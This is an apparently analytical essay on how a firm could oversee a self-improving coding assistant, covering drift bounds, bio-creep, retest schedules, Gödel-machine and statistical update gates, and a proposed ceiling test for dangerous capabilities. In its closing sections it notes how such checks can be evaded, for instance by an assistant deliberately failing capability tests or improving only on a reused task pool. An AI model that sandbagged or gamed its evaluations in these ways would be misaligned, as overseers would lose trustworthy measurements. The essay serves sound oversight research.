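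The skill library is harder to cap, because a skill is a program. With no limit on length, the reachable family could include any program. Suppose the firm limits the whole library to 1,000 bytes, about a dozen lines of code, and forbids skills from calling outside services that may themselves change. The library then has at most about 2⁸⁰⁰⁰ possible contents, and *K* is 8,000. With 10,000 validation examples, Two-Gate would require a gain of about 180 points, above the maximum of 100, so no skill could pass. The firm would need roughly 33,000 examples before any skill could pass. Even this size limit would not exclude harmful skills, because a script that deletes every table in a database fits into a few hundred bytes.

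## Limiting the speed and the total amount of change

A cap on capacity is impractical for most of the coding assistant, but the firm can limit how far and how fast the assistant changes. How well such a limit works depends on what the firm compares each new version with. Suppose an alarm sounds whenever a version scores at least 1 point more than the one before it. Forty updates of 0.8 points each would add 32 points without setting it off. If the firm instead compares each version with the approved baseline, the alarm sounds at the second update, when the total gain is 1.6 points.

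A comparison with the baseline is also less affected by noise. On a test of 200 tasks, a gain of 1 point is only two more tasks solved, which could easily be luck. After ten updates of 0.8 points each, the assistant is 8 points ahead of its baseline. If it solves 22 tasks that the baseline fails, and fails 6 that the baseline solves, the standard error is about 2.6 points, so the gain is unlikely to be luck. With a test of this size, 5 points would be a more realistic threshold than 1.

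### Bio-creep

Drug regulators face a version of this problem in which quality falls. A non-inferiority trial tests whether a new drug is at most slightly worse than an existing one. If each new drug then becomes the standard for the next trial, a series of approvals can end with a drug much worse than the original, an effect statisticians call bio-creep.

In *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (2019, later published in *Biometrics*), Feng, Emerson and Simon studied whether repeatedly approving changes could gradually make medical software that keeps learning less accurate. The US Food and Drug Administration had proposed that manufacturers agree on an approval procedure with it in advance and then deploy any change that passes the procedure. The agency had not specified the procedure, so the researchers simulated six.

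The simulated software classifies patients as ill or healthy. Its sensitivity is the share of ill patients it classifies as ill, and its specificity is the share of healthy patients it classifies as healthy. A new version is acceptable if it is at most 5 points worse than the comparison version on either measure and better on at least one. In the first simulation, each proposal was 2.5 points worse on one measure and 1.25 points better on the other, and the measure that got worse alternated from one proposal to the next. Each step is acceptable, but every two steps lower both measures by 1.25 points. In another simulation, the proposals improved for 15 periods, then alternated between ten periods of getting worse and ten of getting better.

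| Policy | What a new version must pass | Final sensitivity, steady decline | Final sensitivity, rise and fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | Nothing, because no update is allowed | 78.8% | 69.7% |
| Blind | Nothing, because every update is allowed | No better than chance | 71.1% |
| Reset | Comparison with the last approved version | 71.5% | 80.1% |
| Baseline | Comparison with the first version | 77.9% | 74.9% |
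| BAC | Comparison with all approved versions, under a limit on expected bad approvals | 77.8% | 79.9% |
| BABR | As for BAC, but proven improvements loosen the limit | 77.7% | 79.9% |

Reset suffered from bio-creep, losing about 7 points over roughly nine approved updates. Baseline prevented that, but did badly when quality rose and fell, because once the software was well above its first version, it could lose most of its gains and still pass. The policy approved about 42 updates. The same could happen to the coding assistant. If its baseline refuses 90 per cent of harmful requests and a later version refuses 99 per cent, a check against the baseline alone would allow the refusal rate to fall back to 90 per cent. The firm therefore has to compare each new version with both the baseline and the versions approved since.

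The stricter policies slightly reduced sensitivity when every proposal was a large improvement. Average sensitivity over 20 periods was 75.7 per cent under BABR, 77.1 under Reset and 79.0 under Blind. But the stricter policies failed when the ranking of versions changed over time. In that simulation BAC ended at 63.3 per cent, 14 points below the version it started with. A follow-up, *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020), designs policies for shifting data. Feng and colleagues doubted that an automatic policy could control errors indefinitely without blocking many good updates, and suggested a full review by experts every couple of years.

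### Choosing a distance

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative proposes drift bounds, which require a deployed model to stay within a measurable distance of its evaluated state and to be re-evaluated if it goes further. The Initiative says the idea is not fully developed and does not specify a distance. Drift bounds also limit drift only between approvals. If the firm allows 5 points of drift and approves a new baseline ten times, the assistant can end up 50 points ahead of the original baseline.

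**Distance in weights** takes the least computation. The training job can subtract the baseline's weights from the new ones, square the differences, add them up and take the square root. It can then hold back any checkpoint beyond the limit until testers have examined it. But this distance is an unreliable measure of how much a model's outputs have changed. The toy models A and B gave identical answers before training, although their weights were 3.1 apart. The single training step that raised model B's output from 1 to 2.62 moved its weights by only 0.4.

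Real models show a similar effect. In *Not How Many, But Which*, Sehanobish and Lovering (2026) used reinforcement learning to train 10,000 of the roughly 20 million numbers in an adapter for a small Qwen model. When they chose the 10,000 at random, the model's score on school maths problems rose from 9.5 to 9.8 per cent. When they chose those with the most consistent training signal, it reached 64.2 per cent. In their experiments, the numbers chosen for consistency moved only 1.4 to 2.1 times as far as the random ones. Gains were much smaller in models already trained to follow instructions, so some of the jump probably came from skill the model already had. A limit on weight distance would still have missed the jump, and such a limit cannot detect a new skill, tool or permission at all.

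**Distance in outputs** covers changes outside the weights too. The operator gives both versions the same inputs and compares how often each kind of output occurs. *Governing What You Cannot Observe* (2026) applies such a comparison to the tools an agent uses. One common measure is the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the old distribution *P*₀ and the new one *Pₜ*:

JSD = ½ Σ *P*₀ log₂(*P*₀/*M*) + ½ Σ *Pₜ* log₂(*Pₜ*/*M*), where *M* = (*P*₀ + *Pₜ*)/2

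The divergence is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they have nothing in common. If the coding assistant starts using a new test program in half of its sessions, the divergence is 0.31. If it starts deleting a database in one session out of 1,000, the divergence is 0.0005. The measure reflects how often behaviour changes but ignores harm, so the firm would need separate alarms for rare, dangerous actions.

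A threshold set too high can also make the alarm useless. *Qualixar OS* (2026), a design for software that coordinates agents, uses the divergence to monitor AI judges, models that score other models' work. It suspends a judge when the divergence exceeds 0.877. But a judge that goes from passing 95 per cent of answers to failing 95 per cent reaches only 0.71 with base-2 logarithms. If the software uses natural logarithms, the divergence cannot exceed 0.69, so no judge would ever be suspended.

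*Learning from Runtime Feedback through Failure-Bank Self-Evolution for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) describes a robot model that updates itself. Each update could change the robot's first action by at most 0.05. The largest recorded change was 0.016, so the limit never affected a decision, though a limit of 0.01 would have changed four decisions.

**Distance in measured capability** is closest to what the firm wants to know. *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (Cai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) averages the absolute change in an agent's expected score over all tasks, so gains and losses cannot cancel out. An assistant that gains 30 points on half its tasks and loses 30 on the rest has the same average score as before, but its distance from the baseline is 30 points.

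They also prove a bound on the total change for an agent whose harness changes while its model stays fixed. An update must raise the overall score by at least *τ* through tasks the agent used to fail, and may change its results on other tasks by at most *δ* on average. If the mix of tasks stays the same and no measurement is off by more than *e*, the changes add up to at most

(1 − *J*₀) + Σ(*Z* − *τ* + *e*) + 2Σ(1 − *Z*)(*δ* + *e*)

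where *J*₀ is the baseline's average score, *Z* is the failure rate before each update, and the sums run over the accepted updates. Let *J*₀ be 0.6, *Z* about 0.4, *τ* 0.05, *δ* 0.03 and *e* 0.01. The bound starts at 0.4 and grows by about 0.41 with each update. After two updates it is 1.22, but the distance can never exceed 1, so the bound no longer excludes anything. The firm would learn more by running the baseline and the current version on the same tasks.

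Even then it would miss abilities that the tasks don't cover, and noise would inflate the result. If two identical assistants each have a 50 per cent chance of solving every task, and the firm runs each task three times, their scores on a task will differ by 31 points on average. The firm should therefore compare the baseline with itself first, using the same number of runs, and set the threshold above the difference that chance produces. *Recursive Governance* (2026) reports false alarms about 90 per cent of the time when the threshold came from samples of the wrong size. It also recommends two thresholds, so that a moderate excess leads to a human review and only an excess of more than half takes the agent offline.

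### How often to test again

A trigger works only if someone measures the distance. Let *U* be the largest unmeasured gain the firm will tolerate and *g* the largest gain it expects from one update. It then has to test again after at most

*n* = *U*/*g*

updates, rounded down. If *U* is 5 points and *g* is 0.8, *n* is 6, so a firm that retrains weekly has to test every six weeks. If it also adopts 20 skills a week, each worth at most 0.05 points, the assistant can gain 1.8 points a week and the interval shrinks to two weeks. The last test may also have been wrong. If the true score could be 2 points higher than the measured one, only 3 points of tolerance remain, and the firm has to test every week.

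The same calculation gives a speed limit. If the firm can run a full test only every four weeks, the assistant may gain at most 3/4 = 0.75 points a week. The weekly checkpoint alone can add more than that, so the firm would have to retrain less often.

This assumes that every update adds capability. When changes go in both directions, they partly cancel. Zhang and Esposito (2026), in *Reliability of AI Agents*, treat them as random movement with variance *q* per week. If *P* is the variance left by the last test's error, the uncertainty reaches a change of size *D* after

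*s* = (*D*² − *P*)/*q* weeks

They applied this to Zara, an agent that interviews job applicants, using human ratings of 2,611 recordings made between March and August 2026. Two reviewers who scored the same batches differed by 0.79 standard deviations, and when the stricter one joined, his scores hid almost all of the agent's improvement. A firm that changes its graders, human or automatic, must therefore have the new ones score some old sessions too.

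After correcting for the reviewers, Zhang and Esposito estimated a weekly movement of 0.086 standard deviations that the firm's record of deployments did not explain, so *q* is 0.086², or about 0.0074. The largest change around a deployment was 0.20, and *P* is about 0.003. This gives (0.20² − 0.003)/0.0074, or about five weeks, after which the firm could no longer tell whether a change that large had happened. The estimate is rough because there were only 14 batches of recordings, and the data are consistent with anything from 1 to 21 weeks.

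Zara also changed unevenly. The largest shift, 0.34 standard deviations, came between the batches of 21 May and 1 June, when the firm had recorded no deployment. Without that shift, the estimated weekly change was zero. A firm that tested on 21 May and relied on the result for five weeks could have been badly wrong within 11 days. The cause might have been an unrecorded change of settings, an update by the model's supplier or a different mix of applicants, and the data cannot separate these. Here the agent got better at its job, but a dangerous ability could appear just as abruptly.

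The formula for *n* also fails if there is a jump, because *g* is only an expected value. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* finds that existing studies do not establish how often agents drift without an attacker, so the firm has to rely on its own history. Suppose none of its last 40 updates added more than 0.8 points. If the next updates come from the same process, the chance that each one adds more than 0.8 points could still be as high as 7 per cent (the upper limit at 95 per cent confidence). The chance of at least one such jump in six updates could be as high as 36 per cent.

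Testing more often shortens the time a jump in capability can go unnoticed, but the assistant is already in use when the test detects it. To detect a jump earlier, the firm has to test the update before adopting it. It could do this for new weights, tools and permissions, which seem most likely to cause jumps, and rely on the regular tests to detect the accumulation of small changes.

### When growth feeds on itself

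A fixed interval also becomes too long if a more capable system improves faster. A simple model of this is

*dI*/*dt* = *aI^p*

where *I* is capability, *a* sets the pace and *p* determines how strongly capability speeds up its own growth. If *p* is above 1, the solution reaches infinity after a finite time:

*T* = *I*(0)^(1−*p*) / (*a*(*p* − 1))

With *I*(0) = 1, *a* = 0.5 a year and *p* = 1.5, this is 1/(0.5 × 0.5) = 4 years. If *p* is 1 or less, *I* keeps growing but stays finite at every date.

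| Years | *p* = 0.5 | *p* = 1 | *p* = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.56 | 1.65 | 1.78 |
| 2 | 2.25 | 2.72 | 4.00 |
| 3 | 3.06 | 4.48 | 16.00 |
| 4 | 4.00 | 7.39 | Infinite |

The three cases look similar after a year. No real system becomes infinitely capable, so the divergence means only that this model stops describing growth accurately before year 4.

Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari (2025), in *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity*, ask whether limited resources can rule out divergence. They assume that growth is at most Φ(*I*) × *φ*(*t*). Here *φ* is the tightest of the limits set by power, input and output bandwidth, and memory bandwidth, and Φ describes how much capability multiplies the effect of those resources. They prove that *I* stays finite at every date if *φ* adds up to a finite amount over any finite period and

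∫ *dI*/Φ(*I*) = ∞

when the integral runs from the starting capability to infinity. A fixed power supply meets the condition on *φ*. The condition on Φ holds if Φ grows roughly in proportion to *I* or more slowly, but fails if it grows like *I*^1.5. In the four-year example, *φ* is constant at 0.5 and *I* still diverges. A power cap therefore rules out divergence only together with an assumption about self-improvement, which is the very thing in dispute.

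The physical limit is also very loose. It rests on Landauer's principle, which sets the minimum energy needed to erase one bit. At 27 °C, 1 megawatt is enough to erase up to 3.5 × 10²⁶ bits a second. To turn this into a limit on growth, an operator has to know the most capability that erasing one bit can add, and nobody has measured that.

Growth can be fast even if divergence is ruled out. With *p* = 1 and *a* = 0.5, capability grows about 148-fold in ten years. Jafari and colleagues suggest power caps, limits on computing jobs and evaluation gates as controls, but do not detail their design. The formula in their first theorem also wrongly gives a negative time to divergence if fast growth begins only above a threshold that the system has not yet reached.

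Their measure of capability has problems of its own. For a single benchmark it is

*I* = ln(*L*_ref/*L*)

where *L* is the system's current error and *L*_ref its error at a reference date. Jafari and colleagues also assume a floor below which the error cannot fall. If the error starts at 30 per cent and the floor is 15 per cent, *I* can never exceed ln 2, or 0.69. A quantity with a maximum cannot diverge, so a system could become far more capable in ways the benchmark does not cover while *I* barely moved.

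They propose estimating *p* from how the growth rate changes as *I* rises. The result depends on where the scale starts, although they claim it does not. For example, if *I* grows exponentially, *p* is 1, but if 10 is added to every value of *I*, the same calculation gives 11 at the point where *I* was originally 1. On their own scale, *I* is 0 at the reference date, so its logarithm is undefined there.

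The software firm could observe part of this by recording its assistant's errors on a fixed benchmark and, if it runs the model on its own machines, its power and bandwidth. Estimating *p* is much harder, because small errors in two scores become large errors in the growth between them. Jafari and colleagues give a formula for the number of measurements needed. Suppose the firm wants an 80 per cent chance of telling a *p* of 1.5 from a *p* of 1, with a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm. If the standard deviation is 1 for the logarithm of the measured growth rate and 0.1 for the logarithm of *I*, the firm needs about 2,470 measurements, which would take 47 years at one a week.

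## Testing each update under an error budget

The firm would have less need to forecast its assistant's growth if it could judge every update before adopting it. The strictest standard it could use is a mathematical proof that the update helps.

### Proof before change

Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, designed a program that may rewrite any part of itself once it has proved that the rewrite is useful. One part of the program deals with the outside world, and another searches for proofs. The search starts from axioms that describe the hardware, the rewards, whatever is known about the environment, and the program's own initial code. It tries out pairs of a possible rewrite and a proof until it can prove that

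*u*(rewrite now) > *u*(leave the program as it is)

where *u* is the total reward the machine can expect over the rest of its life. The machine then carries out the rewrite, which may replace the proof searcher too.

If the machine keeps its current program, it continues searching and may find a better rewrite later. A proof that adopting a rewrite now is better than keeping the current program therefore also shows that it is better than waiting, which is why Schmidhuber calls the accepted rewrites globally optimal. But they are optimal only relative to the axioms. If an axiom about the environment is false, the machine could correctly derive from it that a harmful rewrite is useful.

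Such proofs are rarely available. For the coding assistant, the axioms would have to describe what 200 developers will ask for and how billions of weights turn their requests into code. The axioms may be probabilistic, so uncertainty alone doesn't rule out a proof, but nobody knows how to write axioms for this system that are accurate enough to prove anything useful. Schmidhuber also points out that, by Gödel's incompleteness theorem, any consistent formal system that includes arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, so the machine can't adopt some real improvements, however much computing power it has. With limited time and memory, it will also miss improvements whose proofs are too long to find.

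### What Rice's theorem and the Löbian obstacle rule out

Two other results from logic often come up in arguments that nobody can verify self-modifying software. Both are narrower than that.

Henry Rice proved in the 1950s that no program can decide, for every possible program, whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do. Suppose a checker could always determine whether a script will ever delete a customer's record. It could then be given a script that runs a harmless calculation and deletes a record only if the calculation ends. The checker's answer would reveal whether the calculation ever ends, which Alan Turing had already shown no program can determine in every case.

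No update gate can therefore approve every safe script and refuse every unsafe one. A gate can still approve only the scripts for which it has a proof of safety, but it will then refuse some safe ones. Rice's theorem also depends on programs being able to run forever. A language model with fixed limits on its input and output always finishes, so in principle testers could try every input. In practice there are too many, since 1,000 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 can form 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ different inputs.

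The Löbian obstacle arises when a system that acts only on proofs tries to build a successor that does the same. Suppose both write their proofs in a formal system *T*. To trust its successor without checking each action, the first system would need to prove, for every action, "if *T* proves that this action is safe, then it is safe". By Löb's theorem, *T* can prove such a sentence only if it can already prove that the action is safe. The first system would therefore have to check each of its successor's future actions in advance, which defeats the purpose of building a more capable successor. It could instead give the successor a weaker formal system and prove that one sound, but then each generation could prove less than the one before.

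Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff named this problem in 2013 and found technical ways to avoid it, which they considered only a partial solution. The problem limits what a system can prove about successors that reason as it does. It doesn't prevent a proof that a particular successor has a particular property, and it doesn't affect outside testers who measure what an update does.

### From proof to evidence

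The Darwin Gödel Machine, which rewrote its own harness, used benchmark scores instead of proofs to judge its changes. Scores are noisy, so a useless update can pass by chance, and this becomes more likely as more updates are tested. If a developer tests 40 useless updates and each has an independent 5 per cent chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95⁴⁰, or 87 per cent.

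An error budget limits the total probability of wrong acceptances over the whole series. Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Gödel Machines*, use one to replace the proof with a statistical test. In the current version of their protocol, an attempt to update the system goes as follows:

1. The system proposes candidates, and testers may screen them on development data.
2. The testers choose one candidate and freeze it, along with the version now in use, the scoring rule, the way of drawing test tasks and the rule for accepting.
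3. They number the attempt *k* and reserve a share *α_k* of the error budget before they see any results.
4. They draw fresh tasks and run both versions on each one.
5. If the evidence passes the threshold set by *α_k*, the candidate replaces the version in use. If it doesn't, the old version stays.

The share *α_k* is spent whatever the outcome, even if the test crashes halfway, and restarting the software must not reset the count. The scoring rule, the test data and the record of spending must also be out of the candidate's reach. Wu and colleagues' protocol therefore forbids a system from rewriting the procedure that tests it, which the Gödel machine was allowed to do.

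The test in step 5 can be run as a bet. The gate starts with a stake of 1. On each task, *X* is +1 if only the new version succeeds, −1 if only the old one does, and 0 otherwise, and the gate multiplies its stake by 1 + *λX*. With *λ* = 0.2, a win multiplies the stake by 1.2 and a loss by 0.8. The gate accepts the candidate when the stake reaches 1/*α_k*. If the candidate is no better than the old version, the stake does not grow on average, and Ville's inequality limits the chance that it *ever* reaches 1/*α_k* to *α_k*. The testers can therefore check the running result as often as they like and stop as soon as the candidate passes. With *α_k* = 0.025, the stake has to reach 40, which takes 21 wins without a loss.

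### The trajectory theorem

Let *B_k* mean that candidate *k* is no better than the version it would replace, and let *A_k* mean that the gate accepts it. Wu and colleagues' theorem has two assumptions.

- Given everything known before the test data arrive, a candidate that is no better has a chance of at most *α_k* of passing.
- The testers set each *α_k* before seeing the data, and all the shares together never exceed *δ*.

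Then the probability that the gate ever accepts a candidate that is no better is at most *δ*.

The proof starts just before test *k*, when the candidate is frozen and *B_k* is already true or false, although nobody knows which. If *B_k* is true, the chance of acceptance is at most *α_k*, and if it is false, a wrong acceptance cannot happen. Averaged over all possible histories, the probability that *B_k* and *A_k* both occur is therefore at most the expected value of *α_k*. The probability that at least one of several events occurs is at most the sum of their probabilities, so the chance of any wrong acceptance is at most the expected sum of the shares, which is at most *δ*.

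One schedule that satisfies the second assumption is

*α_k* = 0.05/[*k*(*k* + 1)]

Since 1/[*k*(*k* + 1)] equals 1/*k* − 1/(*k* + 1), the first *K* shares add up to 0.05 × (1 − 1/(*K* + 1)), which is below 0.05 for any number of attempts.

The tests need not be independent, so the system may use what it learns from each rejection to choose its next proposal. If the score measures the same thing throughout and nothing except these updates changes the system, there is also at least a 95 per cent probability that the system's true score never falls.

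The guarantee covers only the object that the testers froze. A certificate for this week's checkpoint does not extend to the retraining job that produced it, so next week's checkpoint needs its own test. The theorem also counts accepting an update that makes no difference as an error, just like accepting one that does damage, and gives no bound on how bad a wrong acceptance could be.

### How much evidence the budget demands

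For a test with a fixed number of tasks, Wu and colleagues give a sample size that is enough to detect a true gain *μ* with probability 1 − *β*:

*n* > (2/*μ*²) × (√ln(1/*α_k*) + √ln(1/*β*))²

The table applies the formula to a gain of 2 percentage points, with an 80 per cent chance of detecting that gain. The formula allows for the noisiest results the scale permits, and a test suited to the data can need far fewer tasks. The last column gives a rough calculation for a test that uses only tasks where the two versions differ, assuming they differ on one task in ten.

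| Attempt | Share of the budget | Paired tasks by the formula | Paired tasks if versions differ on 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5% | 51,000 | 2,000 |
| 2 | 0.83% | 60,000 | 2,600 |
| 10 | 0.045% | 82,000 | 4,300 |
| 52 | 0.0018% | 105,000 | 6,200 |

The number of tasks needed to test a skill depends much more on the size of the gain than on the number of the attempt. By the formula, a skill that adds 0.05 points would need 81 million tasks at the first attempt, 1,600 times as many as one that adds 2 points. The firm therefore cannot certify its 400 weekly skills one by one. It could test each week's skills and checkpoint as a single update, but the result would apply to the bundle as a whole, so a harmful skill could pass along with useful ones.

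The need for fresh tasks may be the hardest condition to meet. *Self-Evolving Agent Harness* proposes a similar rule for *T* rounds with up to *K* candidates each, in which the measured gain on *m* new tasks must exceed √(2 ln(*KT*/*δ*)/*m*), where *δ* is the error budget. With 20 candidates a week for a year, a 5 per cent budget and 10,000 tasks, the threshold is 4.5 percentage points. The paper warns that two published systems, HarnessBank and Self-Harness, reuse the same tasks during their search, and that neither keeping the tasks secret nor correcting for the number of comparisons makes those tests independent. The rule also tests only the average gain, so a candidate can pass while getting worse at one group of tasks.

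Wu and colleagues offer a partial solution. Testers can reuse one large pool of tasks, drawing from it at random for each attempt, even if some tasks repeat, as long as they freeze the candidate before the draw. The certificate then applies to the average over that pool. A system that gets feedback from the pool for long enough may improve on those tasks without improving elsewhere, and the certificate would still be correct.

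### Experiments with the Statistical Gödel Machine

In their main experiment, Wu and colleagues updated a numerical method for computing areas under curves. Its only setting was how finely to divide the curve, with seven options, and its score was the share of 36 problems solved to within a given error. Because the researchers could calculate every option's true score, they knew which updates had been wrongly accepted. They ran 2,000 series of 40 rounds for each of two error limits.

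With the looser limit, a gate that accepted any candidate ahead on eight test problems made at least one wrong acceptance in 76.5 per cent of the series. The Statistical Gödel Machine made none, which puts the true rate below about 0.2 per cent. Its final score was slightly higher (77.66 against 75.82 per cent), but it used about 8.9 times as many evaluations. With the stricter limit, neither gate made a wrong acceptance and both reached 60.96 per cent, although the Statistical Gödel Machine used about three times as many evaluations.

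The benefit came from proper testing, not from the shrinking budget. A gate that tested every candidate at a constant 5 per cent level also wrongly accepted none, used fewer evaluations and scored 77.68 per cent.

A second set of simulations shows that the budget can make the system reject useful updates. Here every comparison is a win or a loss, and the candidates include useful, useless and harmful updates. When good candidates won 62.5 per cent of their comparisons, switching from the constant 5 per cent level to the budget reduced the share of series with a wrong acceptance from 3.95 to 0.15 per cent, but it also reduced useful acceptances from 5.36 to 5.03 per series. When good candidates won only 55 per cent of comparisons, useful acceptances fell from 1.30 to 0.32 per series and the total improvement shrank by about three quarters. The system gave up these gains mostly to avoid harmless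 mistakes, since nearly all the errors that the budget prevented were acceptances of updates that made no difference.

Part of that loss occurred because the test was weak at detecting small gains, but a better test could not have recovered all of it. With at most 512 comparisons and the tenth attempt's share of the error budget, the test has only a 4.6 per cent chance of detecting a candidate that wins 55 per cent of comparisons. The best mathematically possible test would have a 14.6 per cent chance.

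Wu and colleagues also ran the protocol on a real neural network, a small image classifier trained on photographs in 100 categories (ImageNet-100). In each round, they trained three copies of the current model further, each at a different learning rate (the size of the training steps), and chose the copy that did best on development data. They then compared that copy with the current model on 25,000 random draws from a separate pool.

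In round 1, only the candidate was right on 3,941 draws and only the parent on 954, so the gate accepted the candidate. Accuracy on another 12,804 images rose from 65.4 to 77.4 per cent. In round 2, the chosen candidate had gained 0.43 points on development data, but it won 401 comparisons and lost 405 on the fresh draws, so the gate kept the parent. The run shows that the protocol works from start to finish with a real model, but two attempts are too few to measure its long-run error rate. Testing both candidates at a constant 5 per cent level would also have led to the same decisions.

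The researchers have also become stricter about their own evidence. In earlier graphics, they marked updates in an image-recognition test and a simulated landing task as accepted, although the statistical bounds shown did not support accepting them. In the current version, they no longer count those updates as certified improvements.

### Gates that accept more updates

Later designs try to reject less. *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (Sengupta, 2026) builds on the Statistical Gödel Machine in an architecture called SEA. The language model stays fixed, and only the harness and a small component that chooses among written instructions can change. To test an edit to the harness, the gate runs the old and new versions on the same tasks and calculates a cautious lower estimate of the gain. It then subtracts an allowance for how the edit changes the situations in which the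 agent is judged. The error budget shrinks with each attempt, but more slowly than in the schedule above.

SEA's gate accepts an edit if this estimate is no worse than a small tolerated loss. With a tolerance of 1 point, 20 accepted edits could lower the score by 20 points even if each stayed within the tolerance, which is another case of bio-creep. Sengupta states that each statistical tool is sound on its own but that the combination has not been proved safe, because the agent generates its own proposals and influences the data used to judge them. In single runs on 52 programming tasks, SEA raised the number of tasks solved from 24 to 28 for one model and from 29 to 34 for another. The programming system left out the gate because it took too long, so these gains are not evidence that the gate works.

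A different approach is to control the share of accepted updates that are bad, which allows a few mistakes among many successes. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees* (Gao, Qi and Cui, 2026) does this with a gate called TRUST. With the paper's budget of 30 per cent over 30 rounds, the basic schedule tests the first candidate at a level of 1 per cent and raises the level by one percentage point after each acceptance. The level is therefore 5 per cent after four acceptances, whereas the Statistical Gödel Machine's level only falls. A language model can shift some of the budget towards promising candidates, and the guarantee holds even if it picks the wrong ones.

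They compared five gates on question answering and programming, with two models and five runs of each combination. The figures below are averages over the six combinations of task and model. PACE controls the error in each round separately, and the two SGM gates are their own versions of the Statistical Gödel Machine.

| Gate | Final gain (points) | Accepted updates that were no improvement | Improving candidates accepted |
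|---|---|---|---|
| Accept any higher score | 23.6 | 45.6% | 50.6% |
| PACE | 22.4 | 1.1% | 8.4% |
| SGM, first version | 0 | None accepted | 0% |
| SGM, second version | 2.8 | 0% | 0.6% |
| TRUST | 24.8 | 2.8% | 14.3% |

One SGM gate never accepted an update, and the other accepted three in 30 runs. So few acceptances are unsurprising with only 200 validation tasks. At that sample size and a 5 per cent error budget, the fixed-sample test of Wu and colleagues requires a lead of 19 points at the first attempt and 28 at the tenth.

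TRUST did best in its designers' own comparison, but the careless gate finished only 1.2 points behind. TRUST's formal guarantee is also much weaker than its results. Under the guarantee, on average, at most 30 per cent of accepted updates will lower the score by 10 points or more, but any number of updates could each lower it by 9 points. The guarantee also assumes a limit on the bias from reusing validation tasks, and the researchers have no method for estimating that limit from data.

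Cai and colleagues, whose paper first appeared under the title *Safe Harness Self-Evolution*, turn the requirements behind their bound on total change into an update gate. It shares the name Two-Gate with the capacity rule but is a different one. As before, *τ* is the gain in overall score required from tasks the agent used to fail, *δ* the average change allowed on the others, and *Z* the failure rate. If each estimate may be off by *e*, the guaranteed gain is

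*τ* − *e* − (1 − *Z* + *e*)(*δ* + *e*)

and the gate accepts only if this is positive. With *τ* = 0.05, *δ* = 0.03, *e* = 0.01 and *Z* = 0.4, it is 0.05 − 0.01 − 0.61 × 0.04, or about 1.6 points. Over a series of updates these guaranteed gains add up, and an error budget limits the chance that any of them is wrong.

Their experiment measures how many good updates a gate can miss. Three methods produced 288 candidate changes to an agent that solves data-analysis problems in Python. The gate, which used 48 validation tasks for each of four groups, approved two. When the researchers reran all the candidates on other tasks, about a third appeared to meet the target, although that share is very uncertain. A closer test of one rejected candidate found a gain of at least 5.6 points. The gate had originally rejected it because the lower end of its estimated gain from previously failed tasks was 3.8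 points, below the required 5, even though the estimate itself was 14.6.

### Certified improvement has no ceiling

All these gates test whether an update makes the system better, or at least not much worse, but none tests whether it makes the system too capable. If the Statistical Gödel Machine accepts 20 updates that each add 2 points, the system ends up 40 points ahead, and the error budget has worked as intended, because it only limits the chance that the true score ever falls. If the score includes tasks such as finding security flaws, the gate selects for that ability. Otherwise, the ability can grow without being measured.

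Two of the theoretical results resemble a ceiling. Wu and colleagues prove that if every attempt uses at most a fixed number of fresh win-or-loss comparisons, a gate of their kind will almost certainly stop accepting updates eventually. They also bound the expected number of acceptances, but for 512 comparisons and a 5 per cent budget, that bound has 153 digits.

Cai and colleagues derive a "performance ceiling", a score above which their rule cannot approve further improvements because it cannot verify them. With *δ* at 3 points and total measurement error at 2, the ceiling is about 95 per cent. They show that another rule, which measures the losses each candidate actually causes, can approve improvements above this ceiling.

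### What a ceiling test would look like

In an improvement gate, the operator assumes that the candidate is no better until the evidence shows otherwise. In a ceiling test, the operator would instead assume that the candidate is too capable and reject it unless the evidence shows that it is not. The calculation below uses standard statistics and is not a published protocol.

Suppose the firm wants to claim that its assistant succeeds at a dangerous task, such as breaking into a protected server, less than 1 per cent of the time. If the true rate were 1 per cent or more, the chance of seeing only failures in *n* independent trials would be at most 0.99ⁿ, which first falls below 5 per cent at *n* = 299. So 299 failures in 299 trials support the claim at the 5 per cent level, and a single success means the candidate does not pass. The firm could decide beforehand to allow one success, but would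 then need 473 trials.

A series of updates again needs an error budget. The proof of the trajectory theorem works for any claim that is already true or false when the test begins, so *B_k* can also mean that candidate *k* is at or above the ceiling. If the firm uses the same shares *α_k*, the chance that it ever admits such a candidate is at most 5 per cent. At the tenth attempt the share is 0.05/110, and the candidate must fail all 766 of 766 trials to be admitted. Because every candidate has to meet the same fixed limit, small increases cannot add up to a large one unnoticed.

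The test can miss capabilities that testers fail to elicit. If testers achieve only a tenth of the successes that a determined user would, an assistant with a true success rate of 5 per cent succeeds in only 0.5 per cent of their trials and would pass the 299-trial test 22 per cent of the time. An assistant that deliberately failed the tasks would always pass the test. The numbers 299 and 766 therefore support a claim about capability only if the testers fully elicited what the system can do, which no statistical formula can establish.

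The trials also have to be independent and represent the danger being tested. Running one break-in exercise 299 times measures only how often the system succeeds at that exercise. To make a claim about protected servers in general, the firm needs exercises on 299 different servers, sampled from the kind it cares about, and few organisations have that many realistic exercises.

A limit of 1 per cent may also be too high. An attacker with a 1 per cent chance of success on each try has a 63 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in 100 tries. To support a limit of 0.1 per cent at the 5 per cent level, the firm would need 2,995 failures in a row.

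A strict test will also block harmless updates. An assistant with a true success rate of 0.1 per cent, well below the ceiling, has only a 74 per cent chance of passing a test that requires 299 trials without a success, and a 46 per cent chance if the test requires 766. If the firm knows how many updates it will make, it can make later tests less demanding by dividing the budget equally. For 52 weekly updates, each test then requires 692 trials without a success. If there are five dangerous tasks and a candidate must pass all five tests, the firm doesn't have to divide the budget between them, because a version above the ceiling on any one task still has to pass that task's test. The firm would need 5 × 692 = 3,460 trials a week, which could use up to 35 billion tokens at 10 million tokens each.

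The firm would run this test alongside the improvement test and adopt only updates that pass both. Rejecting an update leaves last week's version in use, and that version may not be safe either. If one of the 692 trials succeeds, testers should give the same task to the version already in use, since the new version may have succeeded first only by chance.

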